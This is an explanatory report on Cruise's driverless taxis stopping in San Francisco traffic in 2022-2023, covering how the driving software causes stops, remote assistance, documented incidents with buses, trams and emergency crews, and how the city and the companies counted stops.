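# Robotaxis that stop in traffic: the 2023 Cruise incidents and what they show about caution in self-driving cars

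## How a driverless taxi comes to a stop

A robotaxi is a taxi with no driver. An automated driving system (ADS), a combination of hardware and software, does all the driving, and nobody on board stands ready to take over. Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, ran one of the first such services open to the public in a big American city. During 2022 and 2023 its cars kept stopping in travel lanes, in junctions and on tram tracks, where other road users would not expect a car to stop. City officials called these "unexpected stops".

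Cruise usually attributed the stops to caution. In Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers*, a company spokesperson said the long pauses came from a design that favours safety when the car's path is uncertain. That account fits some of the stops, but others started with a faulty part, a lost data connection, an over-careful employee several hundred miles away, or a stranger slashing a tyre.

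The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission sets the terms on which its operator may carry passengers. Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and began charging for them in June 2022, according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with the commission. At first the paid rides ran only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., in part of the city. In December 2022 Cruise (2022) asked the commission for permission to extend them to all of San Francisco at all hours, which the DMV had just approved.

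On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo, a sister company of Google, to charge fares. According to the commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023), Cruise could already give free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour, so the vote mainly changed which rides it could charge for.

The new permission lasted less than eleven weeks. On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit, three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along the road. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reports that the commission also suspended the permit it had issued. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, and the driverless service never reopened.

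### From sensors to brakes

GM described Cruise's driving software in a petition to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The petition concerned the Origin, a planned vehicle without manual controls, but the Origin used the same core software as the cars already on the street. GM (2023) divides the software's work into perception, prediction, planning and controls.

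A robotaxi on a narrow two-way street at night might come up to a delivery van stopped in its lane. The van's hazard lights are flashing, a man is unloading boxes from the back, and a cyclist is coming the other way.

Perception software turns sensor readings into a list of labelled objects with positions and speeds, such as a stationary van, a pedestrian or an approaching cyclist. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) each produce a separate picture of the street, on the Origin at least ten times a second. The software compares these pictures with a stored three-dimensional map that is accurate to centimetres. The labels matter because the car should wait behind a van at the end of a queue but drive around a parked one.

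Prediction means forecasting where each object will be over the next few seconds. The cyclist will briefly fill the gap beside the van and then clear it. The man is harder to predict because he may stay behind the van or step out with a box. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) reports that Cruise used a machine-learned model to forecast pedestrian movement. The forecasts were therefore based on patterns in past data rather than on rules written by engineers.

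Planning compares the paths open to the car: cross the centre line now, cross after the cyclist passes, or stay behind the van. A path qualifies only if it keeps the car far enough from everything forecast to be in the way. Controls then convert the chosen path into steering and braking.

A needless stop can start in perception, prediction or planning, before the car brakes. Perception may register a drifting plastic bag as a solid obstacle, which is a false positive, a reaction to a hazard that is not there. The car may predict that a pedestrian will step into the road when he has no intention of moving, or planning may require so wide a margin that no path round a van is wide enough. When NHTSA closed its inquiry into unexpected braking by Cruise's cars, it noted that the company's software updates had included improvements to perception, prediction and planning. "Perception-driven caution"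 is a convenient name for all of these cases, in which the car brakes, stops or waits because the system detects or predicts a hazard, or is too unsure to rule one out.

The system can brake for an object it has not labeled. Koopman recounts that in the October 2023 crash, the car's tracking of the pedestrian had become intermittent, but the car still braked for "occupied space," which the system treated as possibly containing a person.

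### Four routes to a standstill

Braking for a perceived hazard is usually good driving. If a man carrying a box steps out from behind a van, the robotaxi slows, then drives on when he steps back. Such a stop tends to last seconds because it ends once the system no longer detects the hazard. It does harm when the hazard was never there, or when the car brakes too sharply for the driver behind to react in time.

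A car can also wait because its software finds no safe path, even when no collision is imminent. It may be behind a van or in front of a row of traffic cones, with no route that meets the planner's conditions. The wait can last many minutes, since the scene may not change by itself. At a hearing on 7 August 2023, Cruise and Waymo explained their stops to the state, and Waymo's David Margines gave this as one reason staff had to retrieve cars (California Public Utilities Commission, *Reporters' Transcript*, 2023). Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a hazard that arises when no part has broken but a system working as designed cannot handle the situation.

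When a fault or lost connection means that a driverless car cannot or should not continue its trip, the car has to reach a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. According to GM, the car either pulls over at the nearest safe place or makes a controlled stop in its lane, depending on how serious the fault is and how well the car can still drive. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the standard behind the term requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest available risk. A car stopped in a live traffic lane can meet that standard.

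A car can enter a minimal risk condition even when nothing has broken. GM lists two triggers besides a failure: leaving the operational design domain (the streets, hours, speeds and weather in which the system is meant to work) and meeting an unanticipated change in the surroundings. The second may well be a perception problem. From a record that a car "entered a minimal risk condition", an investigator can therefore learn how the trip ended but not what caused the stop.

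GM and Cruise told NHTSA that an Origin that lost its connection could keep driving for a certain time, unless it needed to contact staff. The public version of their answer leaves out how long. The City and County of San Francisco's *Supplemental Comments & Updated Recommendations* (2023) highlighted that exception for contacting staff. An outage causes little trouble on an empty street, but it strands a car that needs staff help with a confusing scene.

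Finally, people can stop the car. Cruise's remote staff could halt a single vehicle, part of the fleet or all of it. Prashanthi Raman, a Cruise vice president, told the state hearing that these staff sometimes ordered a minimal risk condition too early, out of extreme caution. She attributed about 17 per cent of the stops that needed a field crew to this. Raman also described members of the public who slashed tyres, broke windows or otherwise interfered with the cars.

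These routes to a stop can overlap. Suppose a car meets cones it cannot interpret and requests help, but the mobile network is overloaded, so no answer arrives and the car falls back to a minimal risk condition. One engineer could fairly blame the network, while another could answer that the car would not have needed help if it handled cones better. Any count of stops by cause depends on which cause the counter chooses, and in 2023 the companies made that choice.

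Even Cruise could misjudge why its cars had stopped. When ten of them stalled in the North Beach district in August 2023, the company first blamed limited bandwidth during a music festival more than four miles away. Days later it said instead that a pedestrian had deliberately touched one car, which set off the same response as a crash. San Francisco officials doubted that this explained the whole jam, because the cars had stopped on more than one street.

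People on the street cannot tell why a driverless car has stopped. Benjamin Shaykin, a resident whom Fortune interviewed, came upon an empty Cruise car in the middle of a junction, with drivers honking and steering round it and no visible reason for the stop. A car that brakes for an object that isn't there, a car that has no path and a car whose computer has failed all look the same from outside. The city told the federal regulator that some cars looked "paralyzed" to other road users even though Cruise did not class the event as a minimal risk condition.

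Cruise preferred to report on a narrower group of events, called vehicle retrieval events, in which field staff had to go to the car. City official Julia Friedlander told the state hearing that the city had recently reviewed a handful of troubling incidents with the companies, and that none had counted as a retrieval or as a minimal risk condition. The sample was small and chosen by the city, but it shows that troubling incidents could fall outside the companies' categories.

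### What remote assistance does

Remote assistance is help that a driverless car gets from off-site staff who can see its sensor data. Cruise's remote advisers were contractors in Arizona, about 700 to 800 miles from San Francisco, and none watched any one car continuously.

A session began when the driving system could not resolve a scene, or when a set trigger such as an emergency vehicle appeared. The adviser then saw the car's exact position, live video from its outward-facing cameras, the lidar picture, the objects the software had detected and the surrounding map. In the street scene above, the adviser might confirm whether the van is parked or whether the gap beside it is clear. Cruise's Matthew Wood told the state hearing that advisers could accept and guide proposals from the vehicle but could not drive it. If this guidance was not enough, the adviser could order the car to stay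 put, and a field crew set out to clear an obstruction, restart the system or drive the car away.

At the hearing, administrative law judge Robert Mason asked why the companies did not steer a stuck car out of the way by remote control. Margines, answering for Waymo, said that video takes time to reach the operator and the command takes time to come back, so a command to brake may arrive too late. Cruise gave much the same answer.

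This kind of help was routine. According to Gizmodo, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said its cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and the company added that a session occurred every four to five miles. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. That is ample when cars need help one at a time, but much less so when a fire or street closure confuses several at once. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 in February 2026, or roughly one for every 43 cars, though not all of those cars would have been on the road at once (Waymo, 2026).

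### Three responses to a siren

A car's built-in caution could still put it in the way of emergency vehicles. Greg Dieterich, Cruise's general manager for San Francisco, told the hearing that the system contacted remote assistance every time it detected an emergency vehicle, and that the car itself had three main responses.

- If the emergency vehicle came from behind or in the oncoming lane, the car pulled over to the left or right.
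- If the microphones picked up a siren but the system had not located the vehicle, the car stopped at the line before the next junction.
- In rare situations where it was the safest manoeuvre, for example with an emergency vehicle in the cross traffic, the car stopped in its lane.

Only pulling over takes the car out of the traffic lane. Stopping at the line for an unseen siren is a pure case of perception-driven caution, because the system has evidence of a hazard but can't locate it, so the car stays still. If the siren turns out to be from a fire engine coming up the same lane, the car is in about the worst place it could be. A human driver would look in the mirror and creep forward or aside. The Cruise car could do something similar only after its sensors found the engine or an adviser stepped in.

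### Why an empty car stays longer

Human drivers also stop in bad places, but they usually fix it within seconds by reversing, waving others past or following a firefighter's instructions. An empty car has no driver to do these things, and San Francisco objected as much to the length of the stops as to their number.

The City and County of San Francisco described the chain of messages needed to move a driverless taxi, instead of a gesture to a driver. Firefighters often could not speak to the car from outside. Unless they had a direct line to a remote adviser, their request had to reach one over the city's emergency radio system, and the adviser might then need several exchanges with the driving system before the car moved. A passenger's preference about where to go added another step. On 26 July 2023, it took 30 minutes to direct a Cruise car out of an active fire scene, and two days later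 another took 17 minutes to clear. Both times come from the fire department, and Cruise published no vehicle logs to check them against.

Cruise said its cars understood directions from people controlling traffic, but city staff reported that the cars failed to do so every day. Both accounts could be true if the software handled a standard hand signal from an officer facing the car but failed on the improvised mix of flares, cones, parked fire engines and shouting at a real fire.

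By August 2023 both companies had arranged for emergency crews to drive the vehicles in rare cases. Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson told the hearing that it was not her crews' job to "babysit" the vehicles. Otherwise, crews had to wait for the company's staff, who took 10 to 15 minutes to reach the October 2023 crash downtown.

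## Cruise cars stopped across lanes, junctions and tracks: the individual cases

Regulators required Cruise to report collisions but not stops that only blocked traffic, as The New York Times noted in *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023). So the stop with the fullest public explanation is one that ended in a crash. For most of the others, there are photographs, witnesses and delayed buses, but often no public explanation of why the car stopped.

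### A wrong forecast in a left turn

Cruise won its permit to charge fares on 2 June 2022 (Hope, *Cruise Updates Software in 80 Robotaxis After Crash*, 2022). At about 11 p.m. the next day, a Cruise car with an employee on board but nobody driving began to turn left across oncoming traffic. A Toyota Prius was coming the other way at about 40 mph, in a 25 mph lane meant for buses and right turns.

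According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that the Prius would turn right, as its lane required, across the Cruise car's intended path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The Prius then left the turning lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car, which had stopped in the junction. The employee and the Prius driver sought medical treatment, according to WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022).

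The Prius was real and going much too fast, so this was not a false positive. The Cruise car wrongly predicted where the Prius would go next. The prediction was sensible under the rules of the road, and the police report named the Prius as the "party at most fault". But by braking, the Cruise car stopped in the path the Prius then took.

Cruise defended the decision, saying the system faced two risks and chose the one with the least potential for a serious collision. It also said that a car running the software it released on 6 July would have taken a different path and avoided the crash. Both statements can be true, because a choice can be reasonable given a bad forecast even if a better forecast would have led to a better choice. Outsiders can't check either statement, because the public filing contains no sensor data and no record of the forecasts.

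Cruise was less defensive in the form's section on safety risk, where it conceded that the old software might not have correctly predicted the other driver's sudden change of path or reacted to it enough. The regulator, NHTSA, said more bluntly that the software could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path", as quoted in *GM's Cruise recalls, revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022).

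The recall covered all 80 driving systems running that software release at the time of the crash. Cruise called the filing voluntary, but Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), a slightly longer version dated three days earlier, adds that NHTSA had suggested a recall notice as the right way to inform the public. After the crash, Cruise disabled such left turns across the fleet and shrank the area its cars served, then gradually restored the turns once the new software was running.

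Cruise also wrote that only one such incident had occurred in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. It is unclear what "such incident" covers. If it means a crash, the figure does not show how often the reflexive planner braked mid-turn, without anyone being hurt, for a car that then took a different path than expected.

### Tape, wires and work zones

During a storm on 21 March 2023, two Cruise cars made the opposite error and kept driving when they should have stopped. Two large trees had fallen on Clay Street in Nob Hill that evening, one of them into the overhead lines of a bus route. Firefighters closed the blocks between Polk and Jones Streets with caution tape, according to an SFGate report quoted in Boing Boing's *Self-driving taxis entangled in power lines and caution tape* (2023). The two cars, both empty, then drove through the tape and onto the fallen lines near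 Leavenworth Street, ABC7 News reported.

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the Muni buses and trams, told the state that the two cars had been "unable to detect road closure tape" and that one had become entangled in the lines. It made these claims in *San Francisco’s Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023), submitted jointly with the county transport authority (SFCTA) and San Francisco Planning. But the agencies had no access to the cars' data, so they must have inferred the perception failure from the outcome. A car that detected the tape but mistook it for harmless litter would also have driven into the wires.

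Cruise told ABC7 News that some cars had "briefly entered areas with downed trees or power lines", that some drove on by themselves and that staff went to remove others. It did not identify a problem with the cars' perception as the cause, or disclose how many cars the storm had affected. There is no published figure for how long the two cars stayed on Clay Street.

If the city was right about the tape, this was a false negative, because the cars failed to react to a visible hazard and stopped only once they were inside it. The same filing lists similar failures that spring. At 4:42 on the morning after the storm, a Cruise car entered a coned-off construction zone a few blocks away, near Clay and Polk. On 19 May another drove through police tape into an active crime scene.

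*San Francisco's Motion to Stay Resolution* (SFMTA, SFCTA and San Francisco Planning, 2023) describes two more such encounters with road workers. On 17 May and 5 June, a Cruise car entered a work zone and kept going until a flagger stepped in front of it. The car in the May incident then circled the block and returned to the site twice.

These cases suggest that excessive caution was not the only problem with Cruise's cars. Cars running broadly the same software waited for minutes in open traffic lanes and also drove past barriers that most human drivers would have obeyed. At a state hearing in August 2023, the city asked for "better perception of caution tape, cones & wires" (City and County of San Francisco, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, slides, 2023). Making the cars more cautious in general would have been a poor substitute, because they would have stopped more often elsewhere.

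### Cones on bonnets

In July 2023, protesters found that they could stop a robotaxi with a traffic cone. The group, Safe Street Rebel, campaigned against the dominance of cars and timed its "Week of Cone" to come before the state's vote on wider paid service. In a video that Fortune (2023) quoted, the group told people to find a cone, check that the car was empty and place the cone gently on the bonnet. It complained that robotaxis blocked buses, emergency vehicles and everyday traffic.

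KQED watched two masked people do this on a busy hill. The car's side lights began to flash orange, and the car did not move. The trick worked on both Cruise's and Waymo's cars.

Reporters gave different explanations for why a cone on the bonnet stops the cars. Mission Local (2023) reported that the cars treat cones as sure signs of an emergency, which would mean that the sensors work well but the software draws the wrong conclusion from a real cone. The Car Guide's *Self-Driving Car Opponents Have a New Weapon* instead says the cone obstructs the cameras and lidar on the roof, so the car can no longer see well enough to drive. If so, a cardboard box of the same size should also stop it.

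The cars may instead have reacted to being touched when people placed cones on their bonnets. According to Cruise's later account of the North Beach jam, touching a car could set off the same response as a crash. Neither outlet credits its explanation to Cruise or Waymo. The published accounts don't establish what about the cone stopped the cars, so the cone cases belong with perception only provisionally.

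### Stops with no published cause

On 25 January 2023, San Francisco sent the California Public Utilities Commission an objection to Cruise's expansion plans. SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter* (2023) reconstructs three stops from nine days in September 2022, using photographs from social media and a local television station, and the agency's own figures for delays and passengers. The table lists these with three other well-described stops. No cause has been published for any of the six.

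| Place and time | Position on the road | Duration | Who was held up | Account from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenderloin district, 21 June 2022, about midnight | One car in a pedestrian crossing, blocking a right-turn lane, with two more behind it | At least 10 minutes | A driver caught between two of the cars | WIRED |
| O'Farrell Street at Franklin Street, 22 September 2022, 10:10 p.m. | In the bus lane, approaching the junction | About 21 minutes | A bus and 19 travellers | SFMTA |
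| Mission Street at 29th Street, 23 September 2022, 9:07 p.m. | Five cars across three lanes, one of them over the double yellow line | At least 13 minutes | A bus; 45 riders affected | SFMTA |
| Carl and Cole Streets, 30 September 2022, 11:05 p.m. | Across both tram tracks | About 7 minutes | A tram with 140 riders | SFMTA |
| Unnamed junction, January 2023 | Six cars, two on the wrong side of the road | 20 minutes | All traffic | A social media post in Fortune |
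| Scott and Oak Streets, reported 3 August 2023 | In a junction where the traffic signal was out | About 30 minutes | Traffic at the junction | SFMTA, SFCTA and San Francisco Planning |

On Mission Street, two cars stood in the southbound bus lane, two in the lane beside it and one in the northbound lane, facing oncoming traffic. They left no room for a bus to pass, though a bus can sometimes get past a single stopped car. SFMTA evidently thought the car in the northbound lane had been trying to get round the other four, because it listed passing on the wrong side close to a junction among the apparent traffic violations.

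That reading is plausible. Stephen Merity, who works in machine learning, saw something similar in the Tenderloin three months earlier. He told WIRED that three Cruise cars were standing in a row when a fourth arrived and started to drive round them. If cars from the same fleet queue behind one another or get stuck while passing, a single stop can block several lanes, even if only the first car had its own reason to stop.

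Press accounts of the Mission Street delay vary. Planetizen quotes an article that put the bus's wait at 45 minutes. SFMTA's letter gives the delay as "at least 13 minutes" and the number of riders as 45, so the 45-minute figure may be the rider count reported by mistake.

The O'Farrell Street stop also involved a driving error. The car was in a lane reserved for public transport. Other drivers may enter that lane to turn right, but the car couldn't turn right at Franklin Street, which is one-way in the other direction. SFMTA knew of no legitimate reason for the car to be in the lane. The bus behind it went out of service and returned to the yard, so people further along the route had to wait for the next one.

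The case at Carl and Cole is the most instructive of the September cases because the tram was recording video. The agencies later said the footage showed that the tram had rung its bell and begun to cross a four-way stop when the Cruise car entered without giving way. The car stopped across both tracks, and passengers on their way home late at night had to get off the tram.

Once the car had wrongly pulled out in front of the tram, stopping may have been the right response, to avoid hitting it. But the car should not have entered the junction or stayed there for seven minutes. SFMTA thought a human driver who made the same mistake would probably have backed up and let the tram through. Cruise argued more generally that such stops were a safe response. The agency replied that avoiding a crash does not demonstrate safe driving if the car created the risk.

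The evidence for the six cars at an unnamed junction is much weaker, consisting of one man's post about a friend's video. A video is good evidence of where the cars stood, but the 20 minutes depends on somebody's estimate. In the same article, Cruise gave only its general explanation that its design favours safety, and did not say why two cars were on the wrong side of the road.

At Scott and Oak, the scene offers a stronger clue to the cause. A nearby fire had knocked out the traffic signal, and police and parking control officers were directing traffic by hand. A car that could not interpret a dark signal or an officer's gestures would have had good reason to wait. That would be a functional insufficiency, with no broken part, but this is a guess from the scene, and a failed connection would have looked much the same.

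SFMTA knew of at least three more blockages on rail lines after September, lasting from 9 to 18 minutes, but its letter does not give their locations. The agency had asked Cruise to meet and go through the September cases, but Cruise declined to discuss them in detail, although it had earlier discussed incidents involving the police and fire services with city staff.

All three September stops happened late in the evening, when trams and buses carry fewer people. SFMTA estimated that the Mission Street stop would have directly delayed about 100 riders in the daytime. A service gap also affects riders well beyond the stuck vehicle. The agency cited a study of the Market Street tunnel in which one 15-minute delay caused 2.5 hours of residual congestion.

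A stopped car can also cause a crash between other vehicles. On 10 March 2023, two private cars collided near Shrader and Oak Streets while trying to pass a disabled Cruise car, according to SFMTA, SFCTA and San Francisco Planning. About six weeks earlier, SFMTA had warned that the existing reporting rules would miss such collisions.

### When the cars lost touch with Cruise

The best evidence for a cause other than perception comes from Cruise's own staff. Internal messages seen by WIRED describe nearly 60 cars disabled across San Francisco over 90 minutes on the night of 28 June 2022, after they lost contact with a company server. The messages are more persuasive than a press statement because employees wrote them for each other and had no obvious reason to misstate the cause.

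As many as 20 of the cars ended up at Gough and Fulton Streets. An eyewitness told the San Francisco Examiner that they stood motionless for about two hours, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Engadget's *A swarm of Cruise robotaxis blocked San Francisco traffic for hours* also reports that the street was blocked for a couple of hours, until employees arrived, and that Cruise apologised. Two hours is compatible with the 90 minutes in the internal messages, which is the period over which cars dropped out. A given car could stay stopped for longer.

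Calvin Hu was driving near Golden Gate Park that night when he stopped behind two Cruise cars at a light. The light turned green, but they did not move. A third was stopped in the next lane, and by the time Hu thought of reversing, more had stopped behind him. He got out by driving over the kerbs of the central reservation, leaving behind another driver and a paratransit bus for disabled passengers. Hu estimated that the blockage lasted at least 15 minutes.

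Cruise had had a wider outage on 18 May. According to internal documents that WIRED viewed, the company lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, and staff could not see where the cars were, speak to passengers or use the system that helps move stopped cars to the side of the road. A Cruise spokesperson, Tiffany Testo, said the cars stuck that day had been able to pull over using fallback systems, but the documents describe them as stopped in the street.

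WIRED also reviewed an anonymous letter in which a Cruise employee told the state commission that the company lost contact with its cars "with regularity" and that staff sometimes had to call a tow truck. One unsigned letter is weak evidence of how often this happened, though the two documented outages support its general point. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told the magazine that losing contact might have breached Cruise's permits, because California requires a two-way communication link with every driverless car.

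A connection failure only partly explains where a car stops. Testo said the cars were programmed to pull over and switch on their hazard lights when they had a technical problem, yet on 28 June some stopped in pedestrian crossings. Either they found no safe place at the kerb or the fallback did not work as described. The Origin was meant to keep driving for a while without a connection. These cars either could not do that or did not do it for long enough.

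The cause of the North Beach jam, which Cruise also first blamed on its network, is harder to determine. At about 11 p.m. on Friday 11 August 2023, the day after the state's vote, as many as ten Cruise cars stopped on Vallejo Street and around two corners on Grant Avenue, in a busy district of bars and restaurants, trapping human drivers between them. Witnesses told the Los Angeles Times that the cars started moving again after 15 minutes and drove away (*San Francisco’s North Beach streets clogged as long line of Cruise robotaxis*, 2023). Popular Science's *Cruise’s self-driving taxis are causing chaos in San Francisco* reports that the blockage lasted around 20 minutes.

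The music festival that Cruise first blamed was miles away, in Golden Gate Park. But according to the city's own motion, several Cruise cars had also stalled closer to the park, where an overloaded phone network is a more plausible cause.

Either that explanation or the later one about the pedestrian could apply to just the car at the front, with the rest stuck behind it in narrow streets. In one video, though, a Waymo car drove around a stalled Cruise car, so a robotaxi could get past at that spot, at least.

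Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, told ABC7 News that if the cars stop when phone networks fail, they could block the streets after a disaster, when emergency vehicles most need to get through.

### The ambulance of 14 August 2023

Three days after the North Beach incident, two Cruise cars stopped at the scene of an accident in SoMa, a district just south of the city centre. They stood in the two right-hand lanes of a four-lane, one-way street while paramedics treated a badly injured man. According to the fire department's report, police had to move one of their own vehicles out of another lane before the ambulance could leave, and the robotaxis delayed the man's care and transport. He died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching a hospital 2.4 miles away.

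Forbes obtained two fire department reports on the case. According to one, the robotaxis blocked the "only open lanes" and did not leave the scene; the responders also linked the delay to a "poor patient outcome", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *US reports claim Cruise robotaxis delayed ambulance at fatal accident* (2023).

Cruise responded with video, which it rarely did. The New York Times viewed the footage, in which one Cruise car appeared to leave before paramedics had loaded the man into the ambulance. The other stayed in the right lane until after the ambulance had left, but other vehicles, including a second ambulance, got past it. The ambulance carrying the man passed the stopped car about 90 seconds after he was loaded. Cruise said that its car had "never impeded" the ambulance, and that a police officer had spoken through the car to a remote employee, who had it moved once the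 ambulance had left.

The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, was not persuaded and replied that "seconds matter" and that the problem had been getting to the patient. Cruise's rebuttal mostly concerns the ambulance's departure, and the 90 seconds began only when the man was on board. The footage as described therefore does not establish whether the cars slowed anyone on the way in, though it makes it hard to argue that they delayed the ambulance for long as it left.

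According to early accounts of the death, a car had hit the man. In September, city agencies announced that he had fallen beside a Muni bus as it pulled away and that the bus had struck him. They also called it "inaccurate" to report that the chief had blamed Cruise for the death, according to SFist's *Pedestrian Who Died in August Incident the SFFD Blamed on Cruise Vehicles* (2023). Gizmodo reported that city officials by then accepted that Cruise was not at fault for the death. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 563* goes further, stating that, according to officials, the robotaxi's delay had not contributed to it.

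Neither side was neutral, since a city bus had hit the man while San Francisco's fire department was blaming Cruise, and Cruise chose which footage to show. Both agree that a driverless car stood in a traffic lane beside an emergency until a police officer spoke to someone at a remote location. Cruise published no reason for the stop. A week earlier, it had told the state that its cars would sometimes stop in their lane near an emergency vehicle because that was the safest manoeuvre, so the car may have been doing what its designers intended.

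Three days later a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, and the California DMV asked the company to halve its fleet in the city while the agency investigated.

### What reached the public, and what stayed in the logs

One well-documented stop is enough to prove that a failure can happen, however smoothly the cars drive elsewhere. The tram's video from Carl and Cole shows that a Cruise car could enter a junction out of turn and then sit across both tracks. The internal messages from June 2022 show that one server could disable dozens of cars at once.

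The known cases don't show how often Cruise cars stopped in traffic, because people did not notice or report stops at random. Stops became public when they delayed a bus, trapped a driver or made a good video. A car that stood for ten minutes on an empty street at 3 a.m. probably left no record outside Cruise, so the known cases are probably an undercount and may also be worse than usual.

San Francisco police said that an empty Cruise car in a video that spread online in June 2023 had not blocked emergency crews, according to NBC New York's *A viral video of a ‘reckless' robotaxi caused an uproar*. The video showed an emergency worker shouting at the car to move, and viewers thought it was blocking the way to a mass shooting. The city's own records give different dates for what appears to be a single event, in which firefighters at a fire scene on Hayes Street smashed a Cruise car's window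 to stop it. The city's January letter dates it to 21 January, and its May filing to 23 January.

An investigator would need a car's log to learn why it stopped. The log would show the objects the car had detected, the paths it forecast for them, whether its connection was up and what any remote adviser told it to do, but Cruise kept those logs private. At the August 2023 hearing, Cruise sorted the stops that needed a field crew into four categories, which the California Public Utilities Commission's transcript records as operations, product issues, unwanted public interactions and loss of service, with none for perception or prediction. Its examples of product issues were tablets, windows and doors, so a car that misread a row of cones and had to wait for a crew would have been hard to find in Cruise's figures.

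## What the city, the companies and the public counted

In the summer of 2023, only Cruise and Waymo knew how often their cars stopped in San Francisco's traffic, and neither published a running total. At a hearing on 7 August, three days before its vote on paid service, the state regulator first asked how many times the companies' driverless cars had stopped unexpectedly in the city. Cruise said 177 and Waymo said 58. San Francisco officials said they did not know, but that people had reported almost 600 incidents.

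The totals differ mainly because each side counted different things. Everyone who answered also had a stake in the vote, since the companies wanted wider permits and the city wanted limits on them. The city agencies' figures below come from SFMTA's January 2023 letter and the City and County of San Francisco's hearing slides. The companies' figures and the fire department's 55 come from the California Public Utilities Commission's transcript. The later fire department figure comes from *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024).

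| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City agencies | Driverless cars stopped in traffic lanes, mostly Cruise's | 29 May to 31 December 2022 | 92 |
| City agencies | Trouble of any kind with driverless cars, including bad driving | Launch of driverless service to early August 2023 | Almost 600 |
| Fire department | Written reports of interference by either company's cars | 2023, to 7 August | 55 |
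| Fire department | The same | To late August 2023 | 74 |
| Cruise | Stops after which a field crew had to go to the car | 1 January to 18 July 2023 | 177 |
| Waymo | Stops on passenger trips, in places other road users would not expect, that ended in a retrieval | 1 January to 30 June 2023 | 58 |

### A log built from complaints

San Francisco had no access to the companies' data, so it collected complaints. In late May 2022, managers in the city's emergency management department noticed 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic lanes. The city added cases from social media and the press, and by the end of the year it had 92 separate incidents. It counted a stop only if the car obstructed a travel lane, which excluded cars parked at the kerb or stuck on private land.

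In 15 per cent of the cases, several Cruise cars had stopped together. SFMTA also mapped the stops and found 88 per cent of them on streets with buses or trams, 60 per cent on the cycle network and 19 per cent in junctions. Seventy per cent were on the 12 per cent of streets where more than two-thirds of the city's severe and fatal crashes happen.

SFMTA concluded that the stops were concentrated on the streets the city most depended on. That is true of the reported stops, but the shares don't show that a Cruise car was more likely to stop on a bus route than on a side street, because SFMTA did not know where the cars had driven. Taxis spend more time on busy streets, where there are also more people to call 911. Clusters are probably over-represented too, since people are more likely to report five stranded cars than one.

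Four junctions appeared in more than one report, including Mission and 29th Streets, where the five cars blocked three lanes. These repeat reports could have come from software that handled a particular layout badly, a patch of weak mobile signal, or heavy traffic with plenty of bystanders. Jarvis Murray of the Los Angeles Department of Transportation told the hearing that a city could use the companies' data to find such places, then either review the street design or keep the cars away.

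The timing of the reports also does not show, by itself, whether Cruise's cars struggled in the dark. In SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC* (2023), 81 per cent of the 231 Cruise reports with a known time fall between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. But Cruise told the hearing that it ran roughly 300 cars at night and 100 by day. At that ratio, about three-quarters of the reports would fall at night even if darkness made no difference.

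The reports also cluster before midnight, with about 29 for each clock hour between 7 p.m. and midnight but only about 6 for each clock hour between midnight and 7 a.m. Cruise's paid rides ran from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., so many of its cars were presumably still out at 2 a.m., with far fewer people around to see them stop.

Over time the log came to include much more than stops. City official Julia Friedlander told the hearing that its entries included stops, erratic driving and illegal moves in traffic. The May filing lists 101 incidents for Cruise alone in the last seven months of 2022, whereas the January letter had listed 92 for all companies over almost the same period. Late reports and a wider definition may explain the difference. Nobody has published how many of the almost 600 incidents were stops.

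City officials thought their log held only a fraction of the incidents, and they were surely right, since most people who meet a stopped car drive round it without reporting it. Individual entries could also be wrong, because the city could not check complaints against the cars' own records and callers could not always tell a Cruise car from a Waymo. The city's chart therefore included an "unknown" category.

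### Reports from fire crews

Firefighters separately wrote reports when a driverless car got in their way. Mission Local (2023) obtained about 15 of these in the spring. SFMTA attached a summary of 18 to its May filing. By late June the Los Angeles Times had a count of 39 for the year, according to SFist's *SF Fire Chief Fumes Over Self-Driving Robotaxis Blocking First Responders* (2023). Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson reported a total of 55 at the August hearing, including five from the previous weekend. Mission Local (2023) published all 55 that week.

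These are probably the city's best records, because trained staff wrote them about scenes they had worked on. Like the main log, though, they include both stopped cars and bad driving. The department used two categories for stops, blocking the way to an emergency and blocking a fire station's entrance. It used three for bad driving, which were hitting or nearly hitting people or equipment, intruding on an operation, and moving unpredictably near one.

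Reports rose from 18 at the end of May to 74 in late August, but interference did not necessarily increase fourfold. Fire department leaders had said that the first 18 covered only some of the incidents crews encountered. Firefighters also had more reason to file reports after the press published the early ones and the chief took up the issue.

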